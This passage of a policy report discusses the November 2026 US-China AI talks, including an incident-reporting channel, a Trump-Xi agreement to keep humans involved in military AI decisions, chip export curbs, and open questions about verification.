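The incident channel could be useful even without limits on AI. If each side told the other about serious failures, both could better judge how much careful oversight is worth. But a country might not want to reveal its failures. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) also points out that public statements don't explain who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

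In Shenzhen on 19 November, Xi called for China and the United States to ensure that AI always remains under human control, according to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026). Bessent said the next day that the two presidents had agreed on human involvement in military decisions, but he described the agreement in two ways. In AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), he first refers to "any military decisions" that AI makes, then says that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved." The second version is much narrower, since a person could approve an operation and leave every later choice of target to machines.

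Xi and President Biden made a similar agreement in 2024 that people, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Neither that agreement nor the new one between Trump and Xi includes a public way to check compliance. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, reports that neither side has explained how the new agreement will work. Both countries may still keep it, because each has its own reasons not to let software start a war. The rule may prevent very damaging failures and does little to slow the economy, so it is much easier to accept than a rule for businesses.

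The rivalry has continued alongside the talks. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the American Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including chips in overseas data centres that Chinese companies rent. Bessent said the best defence against dangerous Chinese models was for American AI companies to keep their lead. Analysts in CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) expect the chip restrictions and an unfinished tariff deal to test the improvement in relations.

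Trump and Xi plan to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami. The commitments they have announced so far cover military decisions, incident reports and the exchange of safety methods. None would stop either country from letting machines decide whom its banks lend to or what its factories make.
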